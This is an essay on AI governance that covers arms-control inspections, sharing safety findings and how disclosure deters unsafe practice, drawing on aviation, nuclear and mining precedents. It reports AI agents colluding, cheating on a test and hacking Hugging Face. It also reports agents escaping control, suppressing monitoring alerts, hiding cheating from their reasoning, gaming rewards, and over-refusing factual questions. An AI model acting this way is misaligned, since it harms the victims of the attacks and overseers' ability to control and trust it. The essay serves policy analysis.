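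With that much access, inspectors could enforce detailed limits. They could check whether the jobs that use the most computing power are capabilities research, and restrict how long AI agents work without supervision. They could also allow a company to train its models in medicine but not in some other field. They would look for projects outside the declared sites by comparing chip makers' sales records with the chips they could find, and by checking satellite images and electricity use.

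Under such agreements, a country must reveal enough to prove that it is keeping its promise, but whatever it reveals may also help an enemy. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this conflict is the main reason arms control is rare. In the case of AI, an inspector who can read a company's code can copy its algorithms, and one who knows the layout of a data centre knows how to disable it.

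Choussat and Khoja compare their plan with the inspections in which Americans and Russians counted each other's nuclear warheads. But an inspector can count warheads without learning how to build one. Inspectors could similarly verify a cap on the number of chips used for training without reading any code. To verify a ban on automated AI research, however, they would have to understand what the research was about. Governments can therefore choose between crude limits that reveal little and precise ones that reveal much. Total research transparency would avoid the choice by making nearly everything public.

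Choussat and Khoja respond to the concern about trade secrets by arguing that there is little left to protect. AI companies share information freely among their staff, employees move between companies, and a foreign government could bribe insiders or break into company networks. If they are right, inspection would do the leading country little harm, but it would also add less, since spies would already reveal much of what inspectors would find. Inspection would still have the advantage of producing a report that a government can publish, whereas a government can't easily show its public or its companies stolen evidence that a rival is keeping a promise.

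*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes a different objection, raised in 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He argued that any arms control agreement on superintelligence would be extremely unstable, because a country could break out of it too easily and a lead of a few months might be permanent. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, he expects the gain from secret racing to be so large that L* is close to zero. Daily on-site inspections would make the lag very short, so his objection is stronger against occasional reports than against this plan. It still applies if a country can expel the inspectors and win before anyone can react.

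### Trading technology for restraint

A country that is behind may want something in return for staying behind. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard gives up the most dangerous line of research. The idea comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to seek them and received help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Security guarantees from allies explain part of this difference.

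The leader might prefer to pay the laggard to stop racing, but if it paid everything at once, the laggard could take the money and keep racing. If the leader paid in instalments, it would stop once it was too far ahead for the laggard to threaten it, and the laggard would foresee this and refuse the deal. Sharing technology solves the problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to rejoin the race if the leader cheats.

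The size of the gap between the leader and the laggard affects whether they can reach a deal. When being first to a transformative AI is very valuable and smaller advances are also quite valuable, a deal is possible only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. A distant laggard can't put enough pressure on the leader to share. When smaller advances are worth little, the leader can persuade the laggard to stay out of the race if the laggard is far enough behind.

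Stafford and Trager find that the bargain can survive imperfect monitoring. One reason is that a leader often can't profit from a discovery without selling a product that reveals it. This argument is less convincing now than it was in 2022, because companies can use a hidden model to speed up their own research.

This bargain depends on sharing technology only in return for restraint, and a disclosure mandate lacks that condition. If American law made every company publish its methods, Chinese developers would get them without promising anything, and the United States would have less to offer in a later negotiation. A government that hopes to trade technology for restraint should therefore be careful about giving it away first. One form of sharing that Stafford and Trager suggest is handing over all research up to a certain date. This would be close to delayed publication, except that it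 would stop if the other side broke its promise.

Safe uses are also easier to separate from dangerous ones in nuclear technology than in AI. A country can run a nuclear power station without having a bomb, though critics of the treaty argue that help with civilian programs has also spread weapons technology. The coding skill that makes a model commercially useful also helps it break into computers and do AI research. The leader might have trouble finding discoveries that are valuable enough to satisfy the laggard but don't help the laggard race.

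### Deterrence by sabotage

If countries can't agree on inspections, they might restrain each other with threats. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that a state that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Fudenberg and Koh note that this proposal and the AI Futures Project both describe how the threat of sabotaging or destroying data centres might sustain cooperation between the United States and China.

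Choussat and Khoja treat sabotage as a fallback if either country refuses inspections. A government could corrupt a rival's training data, damage its chips through a cyberattack, or cut off key suppliers. Because the chip industry depends on so few specialised companies, Choussat and Khoja think either country could slow the other considerably.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a country that cheats keeps its lead after its rival finds out, which is why slow detection is so damaging. Sabotage could take that lead away, so countries might tolerate slower monitoring. But they would still need to detect the cheating and locate the project before it became too advanced to stop, and an attack might fail or start a wider conflict.

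Visibility could make sabotage less likely but more effective. A government that sees only a large new data centre may assume the worst and attack it, whereas inspectors could confirm that it only serves customers. But the inspectors' reports would show where an attack would do the most damage. A country that fears an attack may therefore hide its most important work or spread it across many sites, and either would lengthen the monitoring lag.

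## How sharing safety findings and failures changes risk-taking

Companies can tell each other what went wrong even if they can't agree to slow down. In March 2025, for example, OpenAI reported that it had penalised a model when its written reasoning mentioned cheating. The model often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. OpenAI advised other developers not to train their models this way.

A published warning can save competitors from repeating a dangerous experiment. Suppose an experiment has a 2% chance of causing a serious accident each time a company runs it. If five companies run it independently, the chance of at least one accident is about 10%. If the first company publishes its result and the others skip the experiment, the chance stays at 2%.

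Sharing safety findings makes precautions cheaper. If one company works out how to monitor its AI agents reliably, its competitors can adopt the method without paying for the research. But a company may prefer to withhold its findings so that rivals spend time on the same problem. Cheaper precautions may also lead a company to build something more dangerous.

### Why firms hide dead ends

Akcigit and Liu (2013), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, model two firms that start on the same risky project, which leads either to a large prize or to a dead end. Each firm can switch to a safer project with a smaller prize. Successes are public because firms patent them, but failures are private. A firm that hits a dead end therefore switches without telling its rival, so that it can pursue the smaller prize alone while the rival continues the hopeless project.

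Each firm knows that its rival may be hiding a failure, so it becomes more pessimistic as time passes without news. After t months, it puts the chance that the risky project can succeed at

μ / (1 + (1 − μ)λt)

Here μ is a firm's initial estimate and λ is the monthly rate at which its rival gets results. In an example based on the drug industry, μ is one in six (about 17%) and the faster firm's λ is 6.5%. After 36 months of silence, the slower firm's estimate has fallen to about 6%. It then gives up, even though its rival may have found nothing wrong.

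The two firms in the example spend a combined 14.9 years on risky research for each successful drug. If they shared their failures, they would need 11 years, and the cost would fall from $499 million to $382 million. Secrecy wastes 12% to 13% of the value the research could have produced, almost entirely because firms repeat failed work. The loss is about 12% even when the smaller project offers a net profit of only one dollar, because any profit gives a firm a reason to hide its failures. These figures come from a rough calibration to industry reports, so they illustrate the problem but don't measure how much work drug companies duplicate.

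Akcigit and Liu suggest that a neutral body could make each firm pay its rival for proof of a dead end. If the smaller project's net profit is $10 million, the payment can be as low as $4.7 million to the slower firm or $1.8 million to the faster one. They don't present the scheme as practical. A disclosure law would require firms to report their failures without payment, but a regulator might not notice if a firm left out a failure.

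Sharing dead ends means that each breakthrough takes fewer experiments, but also that it comes sooner. That makes AI safer if the experiments are the main danger, and possibly less safe if the main danger is the resulting capability.

Unlike the firms in this model, AI developers have an additional reason to share, because a rival's accident could injure their own customers or bring strict regulation on the whole industry. They may therefore be more willing to warn each other about a dangerous method than about one that only wastes money.

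### Using safety gains to build more capable systems

Risk compensation occurs when people take more risks because an activity has become safer. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe modeled how it might affect AI companies. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that competition can cancel the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough, because companies use the breakthrough to build more capable systems at the same level of risk.

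A simpler race with invented numbers works in a similar way. Two companies choose levels of performance x and y, and the first wins with probability √x/(√x + √y). A winner with performance x causes a disaster with probability x/S, where S measures the safety knowledge that both companies share. Winning without a disaster is worth 1 to a company, and any other result is worth 0. The first company therefore chooses x to maximise

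√x/(√x + √y) × (1 − x/S)

The second company faces the same choice, and both settle on a performance of S/5. The risk of disaster is then 20%, however large S is. The table adds a limit of 50 on the performance that anyone can currently achieve.

| Safety knowledge, S | Performance each company chooses | Risk of disaster | Risk if performance had stayed at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 20% | 20% |
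| 200 | 40 | 20% | 10% |
| 250 | 50 | 20% | 8% |
| 500 | 50 | 10% | 4% |

When S doubles from 100 to 200, the companies double their performance, so the risk stays the same. It would have halved if they had changed nothing else. The public gets a better product, though an accident with a more powerful system might do more damage. Once the companies reach the limit, they can't use further safety gains to increase performance, so the risk falls.

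The model by Trager and his co-authors has a similar limit, which Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary. Companies that care little about safety already operate there, so any safety improvement reduces the risk. More careful companies operate below it, and a small improvement may encourage them to be more reckless. Only the largest improvements are certain to make them safer. Total risk can even rise, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice because it requires two restrictive assumptions, that the improvement applies at every level of performance and that a particular formula determines who wins.

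Frontier developers are probably below the boundary. Anthropic, for example, kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability. A reliable way to block hacking requests would remove much of Anthropic's reason to withhold the model.

Risk can also rise when a safety improvement makes a technology just acceptable enough to use. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that when competing states aren't yet using the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer may do less good than expected, or even do harm. Suppose a company won't release a model with more than a 10% chance of causing a disaster, so it holds back one with a 20% chance. If research lowers that chance to 8%, the company releases the model, and the public's risk from its release rises from zero to 8%.

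A binding limit on capability would stop companies from using up safety gains this way. If both companies in the table had to keep their performance at 20, doubling S would halve the risk. Safety research also makes it easier for companies to keep to the limit, as Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing showed. Sharing safety findings is therefore likely to do more good with a joint slowdown than without one.

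Who gets the findings may also matter. If the loser of a race can also cause a disaster, Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest sharing safety knowledge with the leader, because in that case the most capable companies are more tempted to neglect safety. Public disclosure would inform the leader of its rivals' findings, but it would also release the leader's own findings to everyone else.

There is little evidence of how much AI companies would offset safety improvements by taking more risks. Modeling Cooperation notes that such risk compensation usually reduces the benefits of safety devices, such as seat belts and bicycle helmets, without eliminating them. Participants in the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han showed no sign of risk compensation. They didn't choose unsafe development more often when the maximum risk was lower, though even the lower maximum was 60%.

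### Confidential reports in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots had little reason to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976. It removes identifying details before sharing a report. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, so reporting doesn't excuse recklessness.

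The system has collected more than two million reports. NASA uses them to alert the authorities to hazards they can correct, such as confusing charts and runway markings. These alerts show that the reports are useful, but not how many crashes they have prevented.

Fatal airline accidents in the United States became much rarer after 1976, but that doesn't by itself show that the reporting system made flying safer. Airlines also adopted better simulators, more reliable engines and instruments that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground, which the FAA began to require after the Dulles crash. The reporting system covered the whole country, so there is no comparable group of American pilots without it. The number of reports can't measure safety either, because it rises both when pilots make more mistakes and when they become more willing to admit them.

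AI has no equivalent of NASA's confidential system for reporting aviation near misses. California's law protects safety staff who report dangers to managers or officials, but a neutral body that removed names from reports and shared the lessons might hear about more near misses. AI companies would be harder to disguise than pilots, though, because there are so few of them and a technical description could easily identify the model.

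### Peer review after Three Mile Island

The US nuclear industry also failed to pass on a warning. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators recognised the problem in time. When a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, the operators took more than two hours to stop the leak, and part of the reactor core melted.

Nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. It collects reports of problems and circulates the lessons to every operator. About every two years, it also sends a team that includes experienced staff from other companies to inspect each plant. INPO then grades the plant and shares the grade with the industry's chief executives but not with the public. A poor grade can embarrass an executive in front of their peers, and the industry's insurer has used the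 grades in setting premiums.

The operators had good reasons to cooperate. Another serious accident at any plant could have led the government to close them all. Most also sold electricity in separate areas, so they lost little by helping each other. Frontier developers also fear a backlash, but they compete for the same customers.

Emergency shutdowns at US nuclear plants fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to less than one by the 2000s. This trend doesn't establish that sharing safety information through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) caused the decline, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the Three Mile Island accident, and every US nuclear operator joined INPO, so there is no comparison group.

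At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure seems to have become effective only after the regulator acted. INPO criticised the plant's management privately for years, with little effect. In 1987 the Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a severe letter, and the company's top executives left.

### What AI developers have shared

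The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all of them agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The threats include attempts to steal or manipulate models, and the vulnerabilities include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Members can also share evidence that a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, or act on its own in dangerous ways.

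The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop tests and guidance for requests that could have harmless or dangerous purposes. The Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier developers next.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) credits the first year of sharing with "concrete safety and security improvements" but gives no figures. It also warns that companies will share less if taking part can trigger a legal duty to report. The Forum's members would be subject to that duty, so they have an interest in keeping it narrow. But the FAA's difficulty in getting pilots to report to it supports the argument.

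The Forum's published categories focus on attacks and dangerous capabilities and don't mention failed training methods. Members have a common interest in stopping thieves and people who misuse their models, but much less interest in helping a competitor avoid a method that doesn't work. A disclosure law would therefore probably add most by covering failed experiments.

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI also ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, which helped them avoid mistakes but made them less useful. The exercise revealed problems that a company's own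 tests might miss, though it didn't cover internal models.

Cooperation between AI companies seems to have increased in 2026. In September, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). The three were also working on a standards body (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*). The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would follow the model of FINRA, through which American brokers regulate themselves (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

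FINRA can fine or expel brokers, and a government agency supervises it. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the AI companies hope to start their body by early 2027 without government oversight. Judging by Peach Bottom, such a body may have trouble with a member that ignores its advice. The companies must also avoid breaking antitrust law, as the lawsuit over their public support for a slowdown showed.

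### Findings that also teach capability

Some safety findings reveal almost nothing about how to build a better model, while others are valuable commercial methods. The table gives examples.

| Finding | Benefit for safety | What a rival learns about capability |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt that gets around safeguards | Developers can block it | Very little |
| Penalising a model's written reasoning makes it hide its intentions | Developers can avoid the method | Little |
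| A test of a dangerous skill, with scores | Developers know when to add safeguards | The skill is achievable, and the test can guide training |
| A way to keep AI agents following instructions for days | Agents make fewer harmful mistakes | How to build a more useful agent |
| A failed attempt at a new model design | Others avoid a risky experiment | Which designs not to try |

The fourth row is the most difficult because reliability is part of what customers pay for. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI systems on people's judgments of their behaviour, partly to make the systems do what people wanted. Developers later used it to turn language models into chatbots that millions of people found useful. The method made the models better behaved but also helped start the commercial race.

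The Forum deals with this problem by restricting how members use what they learn. They may use shared information to improve safeguards, for example, or to create training data that corrects a known safety gap. But a researcher who learns a good way to create such data could also use that method to teach a model ordinary skills, and other companies would struggle to detect this. A law that made the same information public couldn't restrict its use. Confidential reports, like those discussed earlier for hazards, would at least limit how many people learn it.

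A regulator who sorts findings by their technical content would also overlook risk compensation. In the example with two companies, neither learns how to improve performance from the shared safety knowledge, yet both build more capable systems because doing so has become less dangerous. The regulator would therefore also need to ask whether fear of an accident is keeping companies from building more capable systems.

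Warnings about failed safety methods are probably the safest findings to publish, because they give companies a reason to be more careful and reveal little of commercial value. A reliable way to control very dangerous models could prevent many more accidents, but it might also persuade companies to build models that they would otherwise avoid.

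## How exposure to regulators, courts and the public deters unsafe practice

When a company reports a failure, its competitors can learn from it, but regulators, courts and the public may punish the company for it. A developer that expects punishment has a reason to avoid the failure. Disclosure deters unsafe practice only if it reaches someone who understands it and can punish the company, and if the company expects that punishment when it decides how carefully to work.

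Disclosure makes a company pay for a dangerous shortcut only if the shortcut appears in the disclosure, readers recognise the danger, and at least one of them can act on it. Suppose each of these has a 50% chance, given the ones before it. The company then has a one in eight chance of paying. If the shortcut saves $20 million, the cost must exceed $160 million to deter it, or $80 million if disclosure is certain. But if the people who understand the disclosure have no power over the company, more disclosure won't deter it.

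### Regulators and local pressure

Regulators have the most direct power, since they can fine a company or stop its work, but they may lack the staff or the details to interpret a report. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would need to know after an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, including how hard the test environment was to escape, whether the instructions or incentives encouraged the attack, and how long the company took to notice. California's incident reports need only a date and a short description, so they would probably include none of this. Arnold and Llerena also warn that if reports stay inside a state agency with limited authority, society bears the burden of reporting but gets little of the benefit.

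People without formal power can also use disclosures to pressure companies and officials. When US states made gas companies reveal what they pumped into fracking wells, residents and environmental groups could make more specific complaints. Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2023) compared water quality in rivers and streams before and after the rules, which states adopted at different times. They looked at bromide, chloride, barium and strontium, which are typical of fracking wastewater.

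Concentrations fell significantly after the rules began. Most of the improvement came from companies polluting less per unit produced, and a smaller part came from less drilling. Companies also used fewer toxic chemicals and had fewer spills. States changed other drilling rules in the same years, so disclosure may not explain the whole improvement. But the evidence comes from water samples, which a company can't improve by changing what it reports.

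Outsiders can detect pollution by testing a water sample, but they have no comparable test for most of what happens inside an AI company. Cyberattacks are a partial exception, because the victim may detect them.

### Investors

In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later, the US Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory, which requires factories to report how much of each listed chemical they release. The law set no new limits on pollution. When the government published the first figures in 1989, the companies named in them lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value that day, according to Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995). Konar and Cohen found in *Information as Regulation* (1997) that the 40 companies with the largest falls in share price later cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries.

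Reported releases fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to disclosure, because the whole country had to report, leaving no comparison group, and Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990. The figures are also doubtful, because factories report their own releases and often estimate them. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, found that government air monitors didn't always show the large falls that factories reported. They also checked the first digits of the reported figures. In many kinds of data, about 30% of numbers begin with 1, and invented numbers often depart from this pattern. The figures for lead and nitric acid departed from it enough to suggest that factories had reported them inaccurately.

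The reporting rules created another error. A factory that uses less than a threshold amount of a chemical doesn't have to report its releases, so they can disappear from the inventory while the pollution continues. Bennear estimated in *What Do We Really Know?* (2008) that this could account for up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts.

Mining provides better evidence. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made listed companies include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. Anyone could already look up these records on a government website, so the law only made them easier for investors to come across. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners were subject to this requirement with other mines. Safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the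 other mines, while output per worker fell by about 0.9%.

An explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine killed 29 people three months before the law passed, and it may have made large listed companies more cautious than small private ones. Companies report their own injuries, but government inspectors issue the citations, and reported injuries and citations fell by similar amounts. The study also found that share prices and mutual fund holdings reacted when companies announced that inspectors had found an imminent danger.

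These results suggest that regulators could make AI disclosures more effective by putting them where investors already look. But investors care about safety mainly when they expect a lapse to cost the company money. A mine stops earning money when inspectors close it, whereas an AI developer that skips a test may reach the market sooner. A problem in one AI laboratory may also have little effect on the share price of a company as large as Google.

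### Customers

In January 1998 Los Angeles County began making restaurants display a hygiene grade in the window. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose and customers paid more attention to hygiene. It also compared the county with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999 and found that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%. The study became a standard example of successful disclosure.

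*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) re-examined the fall in illness with more hospital records and new data on illnesses that doctors must report. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before the grades began, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. Nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading showed the same apparent improvement. The 20% figure is therefore not good evidence that grades prevent illness, though restaurants and customers seem to have responded to them.

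Diners can protect themselves from food poisoning by avoiding a dirty restaurant, but customers can't protect themselves from an AI company's experiments by leaving, because those experiments can harm people who have never used its products. OpenAI said the July incident did not affect its customers' data or services, so those customers had little selfish reason to leave. Large business customers might still worry that a developer with poor security will lose their data later.

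### Employees

A developer's own researchers understand technical evidence better than most outsiders and would be hard to replace. They can refuse to work on a project, leave, or report the project to the authorities. Disclosure helps because staff on one team may not know what another team is doing.

But employees often own shares in the company, so damaging news costs them money, and a researcher who complains may lose a job that few other companies offer. The number who signed the July letter about the pace of automated AI research suggests that concern is widespread, but it is weaker evidence of how many would take a personal risk, since Anthropic's chief executive signed it too.

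### Courts, and harm that no company could pay for

Courts can make a company hand over documents it might not otherwise publish. A company's public promises can also become evidence against it if it breaks them. But people who sue for damages usually have to show that the company caused them harm, and a case can take years.

A company also can't pay more than it has. The legal scholar Steven Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) why this makes companies too careless. Suppose a company worth $500 billion could cause a disaster that does $10 trillion of damage, and a $1 billion precaution would lower the probability from 1% to 0.9%. The precaution is worth taking because it reduces the expected damage by $10 billion. But the company can lose only $500 billion, so the precaution reduces its owners' expected loss by just $0.5 billion, and they skip it.

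Disclosure can help with this problem if it lets the government punish the missing precaution before anything goes wrong. Disclosure after the disaster doesn't help, because the company is already certain to lose everything. In the example, suppose the company would pay a $1 billion fine if officials found out that it had skipped the precaution. If the chance of discovery is 40%, skipping the precaution costs the company $0.9 billion on average, slightly less than taking it. If disclosure raises that chance to 80%, skipping costs $1.3 billion on average, and the company takes the precaution.

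A fine has to be in proportion to what the company saves by skipping a precaution. If it saves about $1 billion, California's maximum fine of $1 million would make no difference, while Europe's limit of 3% of turnover could be enough for a company with annual turnover above about $33 billion. Some precautions cost much more than any fine the company could survive, and in those cases a regulator may have to stop the project.

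### The Hugging Face attack and the investigation

OpenAI's July test used tens of thousands of AI agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. Mistakes in the test had made many of their tasks impossible, and they looked for ways to cheat. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

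Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to find out how it would be scored. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the attack lasted about two and a half days and the agents gained access to five customer datasets. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The information became public partly because the victim was a technology company that could detect the attack and had good reason to talk about it. If the agents had broken into only OpenAI's own systems, outsiders would have had to rely on OpenAI to disclose it.

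Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had planned to stay for two, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data. They saw more than 1,000 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which excluded its response to the attack, its planned fixes, and a later incident in which agents broke into its own infrastructure. OpenAI could also redact anything that wasn't already public, although METR reports that OpenAI withheld nothing important to the conclusions except what is noted in the text. The investigation therefore revealed a lot about the agents but much less about whether managers had ignored warnings, which would matter more to a court.

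METR also acknowledges a conflict of interest, though it stands by its findings. It relies on good relations with AI companies, and while drafting the report it considered that a bad experience might deter companies from inviting investigators in future. Investigators with a legal right of entry would have less need to worry about this. In aviation, for example, officials can investigate a crash without the airline's invitation.

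### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable, because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and missed signs that agents had already escaped.

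The case relies on California's general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The spokesperson also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published.

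Bonta also wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000. But California courts can count much more broadly. In 2020 a judge counted about 275,000 separate misleading communications in Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic mesh implants and ordered the company to pay $344 million. A company can't easily predict how a court will count, so it's harder to say how much the threat of such a lawsuit deters it.

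The investigation seems to have uncovered more than OpenAI had volunteered. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, while Xinhua reports that it had made only 27 of these incidents public. Bonta says OpenAI otherwise answered his subpoenas with little except public information and redacted messages. If so, even an official with subpoena power may struggle to get the details without going to court.

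Some of the evidence in the lawsuit came from OpenAI's own publications. Bonta cites its October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and a research paper it published a month later on how more capable models are harder to supervise. A company that had published less would have given him less to use, so such lawsuits could discourage openness even if they also encourage safety. Legal protection for prompt and complete reports, like the protection pilots get, could reduce this problem.

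### Why OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some training

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in the summer of 2026. OpenAI announced on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) followed on 31 August, and Nolan (2026) described Anthropic as the second of the leading laboratories to reveal such a pause.

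| Change | What the company says prompted it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI stopped research runs in which models could run code or use the internet | The Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model | Signs of dangerous hacking ability, and its own safety policy |
| OpenAI paused some training for two weeks | The attack, the signs from Astra and rapid progress in its research |
| Anthropic searched its records for similar incidents | OpenAI's disclosure |
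| Anthropic paused its higher-risk training for several weeks | Incidents involving its own models |

Anthropic's search is the clearest effect of disclosure. It led the company to report three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems, and Anthropic then strengthened its monitoring and the isolation of its tests. Anthropic may have been learning from a rival's failure, as described in the previous section. It may also have feared that someone else would find the incidents first, but its statement can't show how much that fear influenced it.

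OpenAI's pause is harder to credit to disclosure. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Its safety policy already committed it to pause if a model reached a critical level of hacking ability, and in early August the company concluded that Astra might have reached it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Astra wasn't involved in the attack and that OpenAI informed the White House voluntarily. OpenAI has since released Astra, so the policy only delayed it.

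OpenAI would have had good reasons to act even if the public had never found out. Its agents had broken into its own infrastructure, and a company that can't contain its models may lose data or valuable research. Forlini reports that experts estimate the computing power for investigating the attack alone cost $4 million to $15 million. The new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. OpenAI might have accepted these costs simply to protect itself, although public criticism probably made it harder to resume quickly.

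Anthropic had also slowed some work before any of these disclosures. In February it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had learned to game its rewards. In April it stopped changing its training tasks for about a month while it repaired them. Companies evidently slow down for internal reasons too, so a pause that follows a disclosure may have another cause.

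No disclosure law is known to have caused any of these slowdowns. It is doubtful that the attack was legally reportable in California, and the lawsuit came three months after OpenAI's pause. SB 53 could have had an indirect effect, because it requires large developers to follow their published safety policies, and OpenAI's policy called for the Astra slowdown. But OpenAI first published that policy in 2023, before the law existed, and its announcement doesn't cite a legal duty.

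Deterrence should also affect a company's choices before an accident. SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI ran the July test, and the threat of exposure wasn't enough to make it isolate the agents properly. That is only one failure, and nobody can count the accidents that companies avoided because they feared exposure. Comparing how well developers under stricter and looser disclosure rules isolated their agents before any accident would give better evidence.

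### Should the public see the evidence?

Many proposals for regulating AI rely on auditors to check whether companies meet safety standards. Cotra, who took part in METR's investigation, argues that this is premature. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies may have trained their models to do well on the existing tests without making the models safer. Their safety claims are also too vague for an auditor to prove or disprove. Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more evidence first, and to publish as much of it as possible.

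Publication would help companies learn from one another and let independent scientists help set the standards. These scientists would suffer in a disaster like everyone else but have less to gain from faster progress, so Cotra expects them to strike a different balance between safety and speed. Requiring auditors to publish their evidence and methods would also let other experts spot weak investigations. If auditors publish only their conclusions, a company can hire a friendly one and few people will notice.

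This would strengthen the early part of the deterrence chain, because a regulator can't punish a bad practice until somebody has shown it is bad. The mining law had an advantage here because inspectors already knew what a dangerous mine looked like and had standards to enforce.

The main objection is that the public may misread technical evidence. Early rankings of factories from the Toxics Release Inventory often added up pounds of different chemicals, although a pound of one can be far more dangerous than a pound of another. AI evidence is even harder to interpret. METR's investigators first thought that a term the agents often used referred to a stage of a project, and discovered only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. They had access to the transcripts and to OpenAI's staff, which most readers would not have.

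Misreading incident counts can also weaken the incentive to be careful. Suppose one company has 100 dangerous incidents and detects 80% of them, while another has 200 and detects 20%. The first reports 80 and the second reports 40. If the public punishes the company that reports more incidents, it rewards the more dangerous company for detecting fewer of its own. OpenAI's total of more than 80 incidents is hard to judge because other companies may use different definitions or search less thoroughly.

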